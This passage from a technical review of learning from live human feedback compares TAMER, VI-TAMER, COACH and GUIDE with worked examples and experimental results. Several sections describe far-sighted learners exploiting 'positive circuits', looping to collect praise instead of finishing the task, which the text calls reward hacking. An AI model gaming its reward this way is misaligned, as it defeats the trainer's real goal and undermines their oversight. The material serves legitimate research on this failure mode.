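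A bigger reward for finishing doesn't always solve the problem. At γ = 0.99, the reward for the last step in the corridor would have to exceed 24.6, so the trainer would have to press "good" 25 times instead of once. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough, because the return from pacing is infinite. A careful trainer could criticise every loop until none gave a net positive reward, but Knox and Stone suspect that people would find training this way very unnatural.

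### The same evaluations at fifteen discount factors

Knox and Stone reused the evaluations from the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car learners in 2009. They fitted an evaluation model to each person's third training session, froze it, and used its predictions as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. They repeated this at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner ran for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 time steps, and they measured its performance over the last 500 episodes.

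At γ = 1, the learners ran out of time in every episode with all 19 models, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit.

Optimising the evaluations more thoroughly made the learners worse at the task. With all 19 models, they collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many of them also performed well early on and then got worse, as one would expect if they found the way to the hilltop first and a more rewarding circuit later.

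This is good evidence for reading evaluations as labels, because the presses were identical and only the discount factor changed. But the trainers had given those presses to cars that responded only to immediate evaluations, so they may have gotten into the habit of praising each move. They might have pressed differently for a learner that also took future evaluations into account.

### When trainers can see the circuits

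To test this, Knox and Stone needed a learner that would keep up with a trainer who was still changing its reward. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, uses the predictions of TAMER's evaluation model as rewards for value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration sweeps through all the states again and again, updating the value of each one:

V(s) ← the largest, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

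Here s′ is the state the action leads to. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, every value starts at 0 and each sweep uses the values from the previous one. After one sweep, all three cells have a value of 1. After two, the values are 1.9, 1.9 and 1. On the third sweep, stepping back from cell 3 has a value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21, which is more than the 1 for finishing. VI-TAMER made about 40 sweeps during each of the learner's steps. Its behaviour was therefore nearly optimal for the trainer's feedback so far, and Knox and Stone could attribute differences in performance to the discount factor rather than to poor planning.

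Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used two keys to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a 30-cell maze. The shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone let the workers train the robot however they chose. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, randomly divided among five discount factors: 10 at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, and 7 each at 0.99 and 1.

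Performance got worse as the discount factor rose. Learners at γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than learners at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). This shows that the failure at high discount factors was not just a result of reusing old evaluations. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but with so few trainers in each group the experiment could detect only large effects, so it doesn't show that 0.7 is as good as 0.

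Trainers adapted to their learners. All of them gave more praise than criticism when the discount factor γ was 0, but most gave more criticism when it was 0.99 or 1. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. At each discount factor, every learner that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any that reached it.

This adaptation usually didn't remove the circuits. Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 evaluation models, or 83.3%. (The paper's preview of results gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the count.) Even among the trainers who mostly criticised, half had created one.

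Subtracting a constant from every evaluation so that none is positive removes the reward for pacing, but negative rewards make a learner hurry towards any ending, good or bad. If the constant is 1, the corridor trainer's evaluations become 0 and −1.5, and the learner gains nothing by pacing. Now suppose the constant is 2 and the wall behind cell 1 is replaced by a pit that ends the run. Falling into the pit gives a return of −2.5 and walking to the goal gives −2.71, so the learner chooses the pit. Knox and Stone reject this solution because the designer would have to know beforehand that every possible ending is a success.

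### Starting again after each success

Constants matter here because runs differ in length. If a generous trainer adds c to every evaluation, a run of T steps gains

c(1 − γᵀ) ÷ (1 − γ)

which increases with T, so longer runs gain more. If the run never ends, every policy gains the same amount, c ÷ (1 − γ), and the trainer's generosity can't change which policy is best.

Knox and Stone therefore repeated the experiment with a maze task that never ended. Whenever the learner reached the goal, it went back to the start, and the evaluations it received afterwards counted towards the same return. In the corridor, a learner that walks straight to the goal and starts again in cell 1 gets +1 at every step. At γ = 0.9 its return is 10, while pacing in front of the goal still returns only 3.61. No policy can get more than +1 per step, so pacing has no advantage at any discount factor below 1. However,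 a sufficiently far-sighted learner would still prefer a loop if the trainer praised it so heavily that it earned more per step than the route to the goal.

This time there were 107 trainers after exclusions. Performance no longer declined as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and the learners at 0.99 had the highest success rate, with 19 of 23 reaching the goal five times. The differences between the discount factors below 1 were too small to be statistically reliable. Learners that received proportionally more praise no longer did worse, and up to γ = 0.9 they did better, as one would expect. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted learner with live human reward.

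### What the far-sighted learners had learned

A short-sighted learner did about as well in the maze as a far-sighted one, so success there alone was no reason to prefer the far-sighted learner. Knox and Stone looked for the promised advantages of far-sightedness by giving the successful learners two further tests without a trainer.

In one test, each learner started from ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. Learners with higher discount factors reached the goal more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 learners reached it within 100 steps from all ten cells. In the other test, an obstacle blocked the shortest route two cells before the goal, so the learner had to find another way round.

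| Discount factor | Trainers | Learners that reached the goal five times | Of these, reached it after the route was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

No learner with a discount factor below 0.9 found a way round.

The results from unfamiliar starting cells are weaker evidence than they seem that the learners knew where the goal was. Suppose cell 2 of the restarting corridor has a side room in which the trainer has never evaluated anything. A short-sighted learner predicts 0 for every step there and wanders. A learner with γ = 0.9 and a map knows that one step takes it back to cell 2, where the praise resumes, so it values that step at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and takes it. This returns it to a familiar route, which is useful but doesn't require any knowledge of the goal. Knox and Stone also point out that learners with different discount factors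 may have had different amounts of experience with the starting cells during training.

The blocked route is a stricter test because the learner could not use part of the path its trainer had praised. Nine out of 19 is far better than none, but more than half of the best group still failed. All the learners also had a complete map of the maze, which is useful only to a learner that plans ahead. The advantage therefore comes from combining foresight with a map, and it was found in a single maze of 30 cells. Neither test showed a learner doing better than its trainer knew how to, which Knox and Stone mention only as a possibility.

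### When the learner cannot plan everywhere

Value iteration can update all 30 cells 40 times per step, but most tasks have far too many states for that. Learners in larger tasks usually focus on states they can reach soon. Knox and Stone imitated this with a version of VI-TAMER that simulated sequences of up to 40 steps from its current cell and updated only the values along them. They kept γ at 0.99 and restarted the maze after each success.

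The change undid most of the improvement. Learners took 93 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time with the original planner (22 trainers) and 272 with the local planner (19 trainers). Knox and Stone again blame praise. All values start at 0, so after some praise the learner values familiar cells above those it has never considered, and keeps going back to them. The trainer can't praise the steps that lead to the goal until the learner takes them.

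A designer could make unfamiliar cells look attractive by starting the predictions at a higher value. But a learner that is too optimistic will explore everything, including behaviour the trainer has just punished, and will seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone thought mild optimism might work, perhaps with the starting value set to an estimate of the average evaluation, but they did not try it.

Restarting the maze made no clear difference to the local planner's overall success, but it may have made good behaviour last longer. Among learners that had managed a perfect run early in training, about four in eleven later relapsed when the maze restarted, compared with seven in nine when each run ended at the goal. The groups are too small for this difference to be conclusive (p = 0.09).

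Knox and Stone also retested the 19 frozen Mountain Car models with the car starting again at the bottom after each success. This improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and at 0.99 it saved 153 time steps per episode. The best discount factor was now 0.7, though its lead of about 8 time steps over γ = 0 could easily have been due to chance, so looking a little way ahead seems to have done no harm in this task. Above 0.9 the learners still did badly, even though the task no longer ended.

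In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. The original planner with restarts again did best. Surprisingly, when each run ended at the pit or the goal, more learners reached the goal ten times with the local planner than with the original planner (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner was worse at finding positive circuits, and comment that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". If they are right, a more capable planner could make a badly chosen objective more harmful.

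They advised using short-sighted learners in practical applications for now, and pursuing far-sighted learning in tasks without endings as research. Their results seem to support this advice. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of ways to learn from feedback, reaches a similar assessment. Poole and Lee credit VI-TAMER with better generalisation, describe its circuits as a form of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the reward), and call for tests in more complex environments.

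### Live feedback as reward since GUIDE

Zhang and colleagues designed GUIDE for tasks with a programmed reward that is correct but rare, such as a point for winning a game. GUIDE adds a trainer's live evaluations to this reward, so the learner also gets feedback between the rare rewards. Ji and Chen divide the method into two phases. While the trainer is present, the learner uses the live evaluations and stores them. After the trainer leaves, the learner continues to practise with evaluations from a model trained on the stored ones.

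A programmed reward for success can break a positive circuit, but only if it is large enough. In the original corridor, where the run ends at the goal, the extra reward for finishing has to be about 1.11 at γ = 0.9, and about 23.6 at γ = 0.99, to remove the advantage of pacing. A designer who combines the two signals therefore has to account for the discount factor when choosing their relative sizes.

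A learner can also use evaluations alongside the programmed reward without adding the two together. Poole and Lee describe earlier experiments by Knox and Stone on Mountain Car and on cart pole, in which the learner has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Knox and Stone tried adding predicted evaluations to the programmed reward, and also tried using them only to influence the choice of action, so that the learner never summed them over time. Both approaches improved on learning without a trainer, but influencing the choice of action better preserved TAMER's fast start. In these two simple tasks, evaluations were more useful as advice about the present action than as part of the return.

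In GUIDE's second phase, the trainer can no longer notice a circuit and punish it. Poole and Lee raise this concern about far-sighted learners in general. A trainer can often correct unintended behaviour during a session, but is less likely to catch new forms of it once the feedback stops and the model is frozen. Many of the Mountain Car learners with frozen models got worse after a good start. Unlike them, GUIDE's learners have the environment's reward to keep them on the task.

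Ji and Chen's successor to GUIDE deals with the bias towards praise differently, by learning from comparisons between stretches of behaviour. A generous trainer and a strict one who agree on which of two stretches is better give the same comparison. But comparisons between stretches of equal length don't determine where zero should be. If a model scores one stretch 0.8 and another 0.6, adding 5 to both leaves their order and the gap between them unchanged. The added constant doesn't affect which policy is best in a task without an ending, but it can determine whether the learner finishes quickly or lingers in a task that ends. For tasks that end, the designer therefore has to set the zero point by some means other than the trainer's comparisons.

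## The case for treating evaluations as comments on current behaviour

On the third reading, the evaluation an action deserves in a given state depends on how well the learner has been behaving, because the evaluation estimates the action's advantage, Q − V, under the learner's current policy. Under the label and reward readings, the action deserves the same evaluation regardless of the learner's behaviour so far.

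MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues made this case in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They call such evaluations policy-dependent feedback, and their learning algorithm, COACH, relies on this view of them. Other researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. That fits the third reading, but a tired trainer would also give less feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for trainers switching from praise to criticism for the same action, which tiredness can't explain.

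### One step, three histories

People on Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. Each participant learned beforehand whether the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider on a scale from −50 to 50. Negative values stood for shocks and scolding, positive values for praise and treats, and 0 for "do nothing".

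Each participant watched three preprogrammed walks. The first two matched the dog's description. The third was always the "alright" walk, so everyone judged the same first step and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's first two walks | Mean evaluation of the step | Median | Standard deviation | Expected if evaluations are advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Above 0 |
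| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Below 0 |

Evaluations after bad walks differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), and the other groups did not differ reliably from one another. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. If their rank tests behaved roughly like t-tests, the published figures imply 15 to 20 people per group.

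This is good evidence that evaluations aren't fixed labels, but weaker evidence that they are advantages. If they were advantages, an alright dog that took its usual step would get 0, because it did no better or worse than usual, and the harshest evaluations would go to good dogs that had slipped. Instead, the alright dogs got the lowest mean. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people had a fixed, low opinion of the detour but were more lenient when a dog was improving. Even for the improving dogs, the mean is well below the median, so some participants must have marked the step down heavily.

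### What a shifting evaluation does to a label

In an earlier version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues consider a state with three actions and a learner that already behaves perfectly everywhere else. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. While the learner nearly always picks the worst action, the state's value V is about 0, so a trainer who reports advantages gives the middle action about +1. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, V is about 2 and the middle action gets about −1. Both evaluations are correct, but a model that fits one number to them will predict something in between, depending on how many evaluations it collected in each period. With equal numbers it predicts about 0, an evaluation the trainer gave in neither period.

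The result can be worse if the learner tries the actions at different times. Suppose it tries the middle action ten times while it still favours the worst one, and gets +1 each time. It then discovers the best action, gets +2, and adopts it. Once it picks the best action nine times in ten and the worst one otherwise, V is 1.8, so the best action earns only +0.2. After ten of these evaluations, the average for the best action is (2 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 11, or about 0.36, while the average for the middle action is still 1. A short-sighted learner that relied on these averages would switch from the best action to the middle one, because the best action's evaluations shrank as the learner chose it more often.

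MacGlashan and colleagues regard shifting evaluations as a useful technique rather than a flaw in trainers. Behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to shift them on purpose. Praising an action less as the learner adopts it saves effort and removes the need to announce when training is over. Giving more praise for larger improvements shows the learner which changes matter most. A trainer can also praise a rough attempt at first and punish it later, which guides the learner before it has ever done the task properly. A trainer who reports advantages does all of this automatically. TAMER treats each action's evaluation as fixed, so it can't make use of praise that fades or later turns into punishment.

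### How COACH works

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second learned function that estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, that estimate equals the advantage. If a trainer supplies the advantage, the designer can drop the critic and use the evaluations to update the policy directly. COACH therefore has no model that predicts the trainer's evaluations.

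Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) for the probability of taking action a in state s, and f for the trainer's evaluation. After each step the learner changes θ by

Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f ÷ π(s, a)

Here α is the step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The update moves θ in that direction after a positive evaluation and in the opposite direction after a negative one. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner updating likely actions more often because it takes them more often.

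The coin-tossing learner in the corridor shows the size of a typical change. In cell 1, a step towards the goal had an advantage of about 0.65. Suppose the trainer gives exactly that as the evaluation, and the learner stores one preference number for each of the two steps, starting with equal preferences and so equal probabilities. Under the softmax, the usual formula for turning preferences into probabilities, an evaluation f raises the chosen action's preference by α × f × (1 − π), where π is that action's current probability, and lowers the other preference by the same amount. At α = 1, each preference changes by 0.325, and the probability of stepping towards the goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. As that probability approaches 1, 1 − π approaches 0, so further praise changes almost nothing.

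The rule converges because its average effect is to increase the return. To average the update in one state, weight each action's update by the probability of taking it. That probability cancels the division, which leaves

average update = α × Σₐ ∇π(s, a) × f(s, a)

By the policy gradient theorem, the expected return rises fastest if θ moves in the direction Σₐ ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a), summed over the states the learner visits, with later visits discounted. If f is the advantage, Q − V, the average update differs from this only by the term V(s) × Σₐ ∇π(s, a). That term is 0 because the probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. With suitably small steps, the learner improves until no small change to its policy would increase the expected return. This is a local optimum, and a very different policy might still be better.

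The same cancellation makes COACH, unlike a far-sighted reward learner, robust to generous trainers. If a trainer adds 5 to the evaluation of every action in a state, its average update stays the same.

However, the guarantee depends on the trainer reporting exact advantages. To do that, a trainer would need to see the learner's policy and work out what the learner will do next, including its mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a real trainer can only estimate the policy by watching the learner. Like TAMER, COACH relies on the trainer to anticipate the later consequences of an action, because its basic rule never adds later evaluations to earlier ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks, with additions meant to keep the number of evaluations low.

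### Simulated trainers

In the later version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an 8-by-5 grid where the direct route to the goal ran through six forbidden cells. Simulated trainers gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did badly, but learned when evaluations could also affect earlier actions |
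| Verdict on the action: +1 if correct, with the same +5 and −1 | Failed because of positive circuits | Did best | Did almost as well |
| Advantage | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The simulations therefore show how much performance drops when an algorithm assumes the wrong kind of feedback, but they can't show which kind people give.

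They may also overstate how badly TAMER handles evaluations that change. In Knox and Stone's method, each evaluation corrects a prediction, so new evaluations gradually replace old ones. The rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print for their version of TAMER instead adds α × f to a running total, so an early burst of praise never fades. A learner that uses this rule should handle such changes unusually badly.

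Shah, Halpern and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), using a version of TAMER that does correct its predictions. It still had difficulty with advantage feedback, so the simplified rule does not fully explain the problem. But they averaged only ten runs in a single grid and write that nobody knows precisely how TAMER responds to such feedback.

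Shah and colleagues also found that COACH leaves out the discount factor, which the policy gradient theorem uses to give later steps less weight, so it behaves as if γ were 1. In one of their examples, the best first move is left when γ is above 0.6 and right when it is below, but COACH would learn to go left in both cases. They argue that this can lead to a poor policy if the trainer gives task rewards or verdicts of right and wrong, although the original argument for COACH still holds if the feedback is advantages. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though again not necessarily to the best policy.

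One of their claims seems to contradict the earlier simulations. They argue that Q-learning also learns the right behaviour from verdicts (1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one), because each mistake removes a term from the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. The sum is infinite, so the argument requires a task that never ends. The simulated runs ended at the goal, so a learner could collect more reward by repeating a positive circuit than by finishing.

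### A robot that unlearned what its trainer praised

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three of them, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that combined simpler lessons.

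One of these behaviours was going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught the robot how to behave around each object separately, but by the time TAMER had learned the behaviour around the cylinder, it had forgotten part of the behaviour around the ball. The other behaviour was driving to the cylinder, which the trainer taught with a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single large reward for the whole journey.

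COACH could use that reward because it keeps a fading record of past actions, called an eligibility trace, and one press adjusts the policy for every action in the record. For ordinary presses, an action's share of the record halved in about 0.45 seconds. For the large reward, it would have taken almost four minutes to halve, longer than any of the training sessions. TAMER assigned each press to actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so it could not reward the journey.

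The comparison favours COACH in other ways too. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used fading praise and larger rewards for larger improvements, the strategies COACH is built for. The failure with the large reward comes from how far back in time a press can apply, which has little to do with how the designer interprets an evaluation. The study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot, but not that it would beat TAMER with an ordinary trainer.

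TAMER's forgetting is more informative, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario to isolate it. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay with many rapid presses, which add up to one large evaluation, and then taught it to move. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it started moving.

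Suppose TAMER predicts an evaluation of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, and the step size is 0.6. The trainer gives +1 for staying. The error is 1 − 5 = −4, so the prediction for staying falls by 2.4, from 5 to 2.6. This is below the prediction of 3 for moving, so the trainer's approval of staying makes the robot move instead.

Under COACH, any positive evaluation makes the action more likely and any negative one makes it less likely. TAMER instead compares each evaluation with its current prediction, so mild praise lowers the prediction for an action that used to earn strong praise. A trainer can cause this failure unintentionally by becoming less enthusiastic as the learner gets better.

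### Reinforcement or communication

Psychologists can study whether trainers do become less enthusiastic and what they think they are telling the learner. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two ways a teacher might use praise, either as reinforcement, an incentive for the learner to collect, or as communication, a sign that the action was correct. They tested whether people create positive circuits, which would mislead a learner that tries to collect praise but not one that interprets it.

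Thirty-nine people rated single steps by 24 different virtual dogs on a scale from −1 to 1. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. For 36 of the participants, the ratings for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden added up to a positive total, and the average total was +1.20. Only one person gave feedback in a pattern suited to a learner that maximises reward. Seventeen praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 tended to praise any step that kept the dog on the path, even if it was walking away from the house.

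In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these data and added new experiments. They report that participants still created circuits even though 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four helpings of praise to nothing at all. The type of feedback made no clear difference. Positive circuits appeared in the evaluations of 36 of the 40 people who could use only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and 35 of the 40 who could use only words.

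All this counts against reading evaluations as reward, but it doesn't favour reading them as comments on current behaviour over reading them as labels. In Ho and colleagues' communication model, the teacher uses an evaluation to show the learner whether an action matches the behaviour the teacher wants, which is close to a label. Since every dog was new, participants also had no past behaviour to compare a step with.

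In their second set of experiments, 37 people each trained one dog that again followed a script, this time improving over several days. Their praise for correct steps declined but stayed above 0. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven consecutive days, and praise for the steps leading up to the house was still about 0.4 the day after. If the evaluations were advantages, praise for those steps would have been 0 once the dog was perfect, whereas fixed labels would not have declined unless people got tired. The trainers' behaviour fell between the two readings, as though they were evaluating both the action and the dog's progress.

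The remaining praise should do COACH little harm, because praise has almost no effect on an action that the learner already takes nearly every time. The decline in praise matters more for TAMER, because this pattern made the TurtleBot drive off.

These experiments also partly support COACH's assumption that trainers can judge a learner's policy by watching. Participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated closely with its true ability (about 0.95 in the shorter experiment), although their ratings of its improvement were much less accurate (0.44). Knowing a dog's overall skill is also very different from knowing the advantage of each step.

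In a third set of experiments, people trained algorithms that did respond to feedback, some built to maximise reward and some to interpret signals. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people are strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found something similar among humans: people expect a punishment that conveys a message but imposes no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that does impose a loss. Trainers also differ in how they communicate. Some use silence as a signal, so Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that take a trainer's strategy into account.

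### How a designer could keep the labels

A designer who wants to keep fitting labels can give recent evaluations more weight, so that the model follows the trainer's changing standards. TAMER already does this to some extent. Shah and colleagues recount that Knox and Stone claimed in 2008 that it copes with changing feedback because it is designed for inconsistent trainers and never stops updating. This approach works if the model keeps up with the advantages as they change, because choosing the action with the largest advantage always improves a policy that isn't yet the best, and repeated improvements lead to the best one.

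But recency weighting makes the TurtleBot's problem worse, because the newest evaluation caused its mistake. In the example with predictions of 5 and 3, one mild press reverses the choice at any step size above 0.5, while a slower learner would have kept its original choice. The designer has to pick a step size large enough to drop outdated evaluations but small enough that one half-hearted evaluation doesn't reverse a good choice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

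Fitting rankings addresses the problem more directly. At any one moment, each advantage in a state is an action value minus the same V, so the advantages keep the order of the action values and the gaps between them. In the three-action example, the trainer's evaluations are 0, 1 and 2 while the learner favours the worst action, and −2, −1 and 0 once it favours the best. In both cases, the best action scores 1 more than the middle one. A model that compares only evaluations from the same state and the same period would recover the right order. Ji and Chen's method partly does this by comparing evaluations from the same five seconds.

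This works only if the learner tries several actions in similar states within a short time, which it won't do if it always takes the action it ranks highest. The correct order can also change as the learner improves. If a robot usually falls off narrow bridges, a trainer who reports advantages will rate walking round above crossing, but crossing becomes the better action once the robot can balance. Rankings should therefore also give somewhat more weight to recent feedback.

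The designer could also ask trainers to judge each action against a fixed standard. Asking may not be enough, and MacGlashan and colleagues did not test it. A safer method would be to hide the history, as Ho and colleagues did with their 24 dogs, by showing trainers short clips in random order without revealing which learner produced them. The trainer would then have little to compare an action with except the task. But the trainer could no longer gradually reduce praise or reward a rough first attempt, and according to MacGlashan and colleagues, those techniques are a large part of what makes training efficient.

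### An experiment to separate the readings

An experiment could separate the two readings by combining the two designs. Participants would watch learners that usually take the worst, the middle or the best of three actions, and would then judge all three actions in the same state. MacGlashan and colleagues collected judgements of only one action. If evaluations are labels, the learner's habits will make no difference. If they are advantages, all three evaluations will fall by the same amount as the habits improve, and the best action will earn 0 once the learner has mastered it. A mixture of the two would produce a smaller fall. If V rises by 1 and evaluations drop by 0.4, comment on current behaviour makes up about 40% of the mixture, provided the researchers have put V and the evaluations on the same scale.

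The reward and label readings both predict that the learner's habits make no difference to the feedback, so researchers would need a task where the learner can go round in a loop to tell the two apart. A trainer who means praise as reward, and understands that the learner will collect it, should make sure that no loop earns a positive total. To rule out tiredness as the reason praise declines, researchers could let a learner master the task and then start making mistakes again. Praise for correct steps should recover if it was a comment on the learner's behaviour, but not if the trainer had lost interest. Ho and colleagues' longer experiment ended with such a relapse, but their statistical analysis of the decline in praise covers only the days before it.

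Even if researchers knew what people mean by their feedback, they wouldn't know which algorithm people train best, because trainers adapt to the learner in front of them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to TAMER (with its original correction rule), a far-sighted reward learner or COACH, without telling them which. All three learners would need the same buttons, the same description of the world and the same limit on how far back in time a press can apply. The researchers could then teach a second behaviour and count how many presses it takes to restore the first.

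## When evaluations are noisy or mistaken

Trainers press the wrong key, look away, and misjudge where an action will lead. These failures need different remedies. Wrong key presses are random, so the next press for the same action will probably be right. A trainer who gives no feedback may approve, disapprove, or not be watching. A trainer who misjudges an action will repeat the mistake whenever the situation recurs, because they believe their judgement is correct. Metz and colleagues list precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback, and collecting more presses improves only precision.

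### Random slips

Suppose a trainer means every press as +1 or −1 but hits the wrong key 20% of the time. A good action then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a bad one averages −0.6, so the sign of the average survives. If the learner goes by the majority of three presses, it is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five presses this rises to about 0.94. A model fitted to many similar situations gets much the same benefit, even if no situation occurs twice.

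Trainers can also make mistakes more often on one kind of action than the other. Suppose a generous trainer marks 60% of bad actions as good and only 10% of good actions as bad. With labels of +1 and −1, good actions average +0.8 and bad ones +0.2. Both averages are positive, so their signs can't be used to distinguish good actions from bad, but good actions still average higher. If ρ₊ is the rate at which good actions get the wrong label and ρ₋ is the rate for bad actions, the gap between the two averages is 2(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Good actions therefore average higher as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

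Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show how to remove this kind of distortion when the rates are known. Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss, the penalty for predicting t when the true label is y. The learner replaces it with a corrected loss that depends on the label it actually received:

after "good": [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −1)] ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

after "bad": [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(t, −1) − ρ₋ ℓ(t, +1)] ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

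Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. With squared error, the correction just changes the number each label stands for. The generous trainer's "good" counts as +1.67 and the much rarer "bad" counts as −5. Good actions then average 0.9 × 1.67 − 0.1 × 5 = 1, and bad ones average 0.6 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, as they should. But a single press can now move the model a long way, so the learner needs more presses. The guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove weakens as the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1.

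In experiments, the method classified an easy artificial data set with 98.5% accuracy even with 40% of the training labels flipped. It did less well on real data. On Heart, a standard medical data set, it scored 83% with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped, while always guessing the more common class would score about 56%. The method did not have the true flip rates in these tests, and instead used rates chosen by checking performance on held-out noisy data.

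The theory assumes that the chance of a flipped label depends only on the true label. Natarajan and colleagues leave noise that varies between examples to future work, but a trainer may well find some parts of a task harder to judge than others. The theory also assumes that the learner does not pick its own examples, but a learner that trains on evaluations does.

### When the learner stops collecting labels

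Taking a majority vote requires three presses for the same action, but a learner that always takes the action with the highest prediction may never receive a second. Knox and Stone claim that this greedy choice usually explores enough, since a good trainer marks down undesired actions.

This works in the corridor. Suppose the step size is 0.2 and the trainer wrongly gives −1 for the first step towards the goal from cell 2. The prediction for that step falls from 0 to −0.2, so on its next visit the learner steps away from the goal instead. The trainer gives −0.5, and the prediction for stepping away falls to −0.1. After two more such visits that prediction is about −0.24, which is below −0.2, so the learner tries the right step again.

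Now suppose the alternative is mediocre rather than bad. The good action deserves +1 and the mediocre one +0.2. After one wrong punishment, the learner predicts −0.2 for the good action, so it tries the mediocre action, gets +0.2, and raises its prediction for that action to 0.04. Each further accurate evaluation moves this prediction closer to 0.2, so the learner never returns to the good action.

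A wrong press can make the prediction negative on either of the first two presses, because one correct press raises it only to 0.2 and a wrong press then lowers it to −0.04. With a 20% error rate, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two presses is wrong. The majority of three presses would be wrong only 10.4% of the time.

The trainer can get the learner to switch to the good action by punishing the mediocre one. If the learner's prediction for the mediocre action has reached 0.2, two presses of −1 bring it down to about −0.23, just below the good action's −0.2. Knox and Stone's claim therefore holds if trainers punish everything short of the best action. But a trainer who does this is comparing the mediocre action with the best alternative rather than reporting that it is worth +0.2, so the evaluation is closer to an optimal advantage than to a fixed verdict.

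Knox and Stone's exception for actions unknown to the trainer doesn't apply here, because the trainer knows both actions and made one mistake. Their Tetris and Mountain Car trainers presumably made mistakes too, and most of their learners still did well. This may be because those learners generalised, so praise for similar moves elsewhere could lead them to choose a wrongly punished move again. However, Knox and Stone didn't deliberately add wrong evaluations, so we can't tell from their results how often mistakes left a learner stuck.

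A designer could make the learner occasionally act at random. If it picks at random between two actions on 10% of its visits, it will retry a good action it had wrongly rejected about once in 20 visits. But where it already prefers the good action, its trainer will see it take the bad one just as often. A less wasteful approach is to track how much evidence supports each prediction.

### Counting labels as evidence

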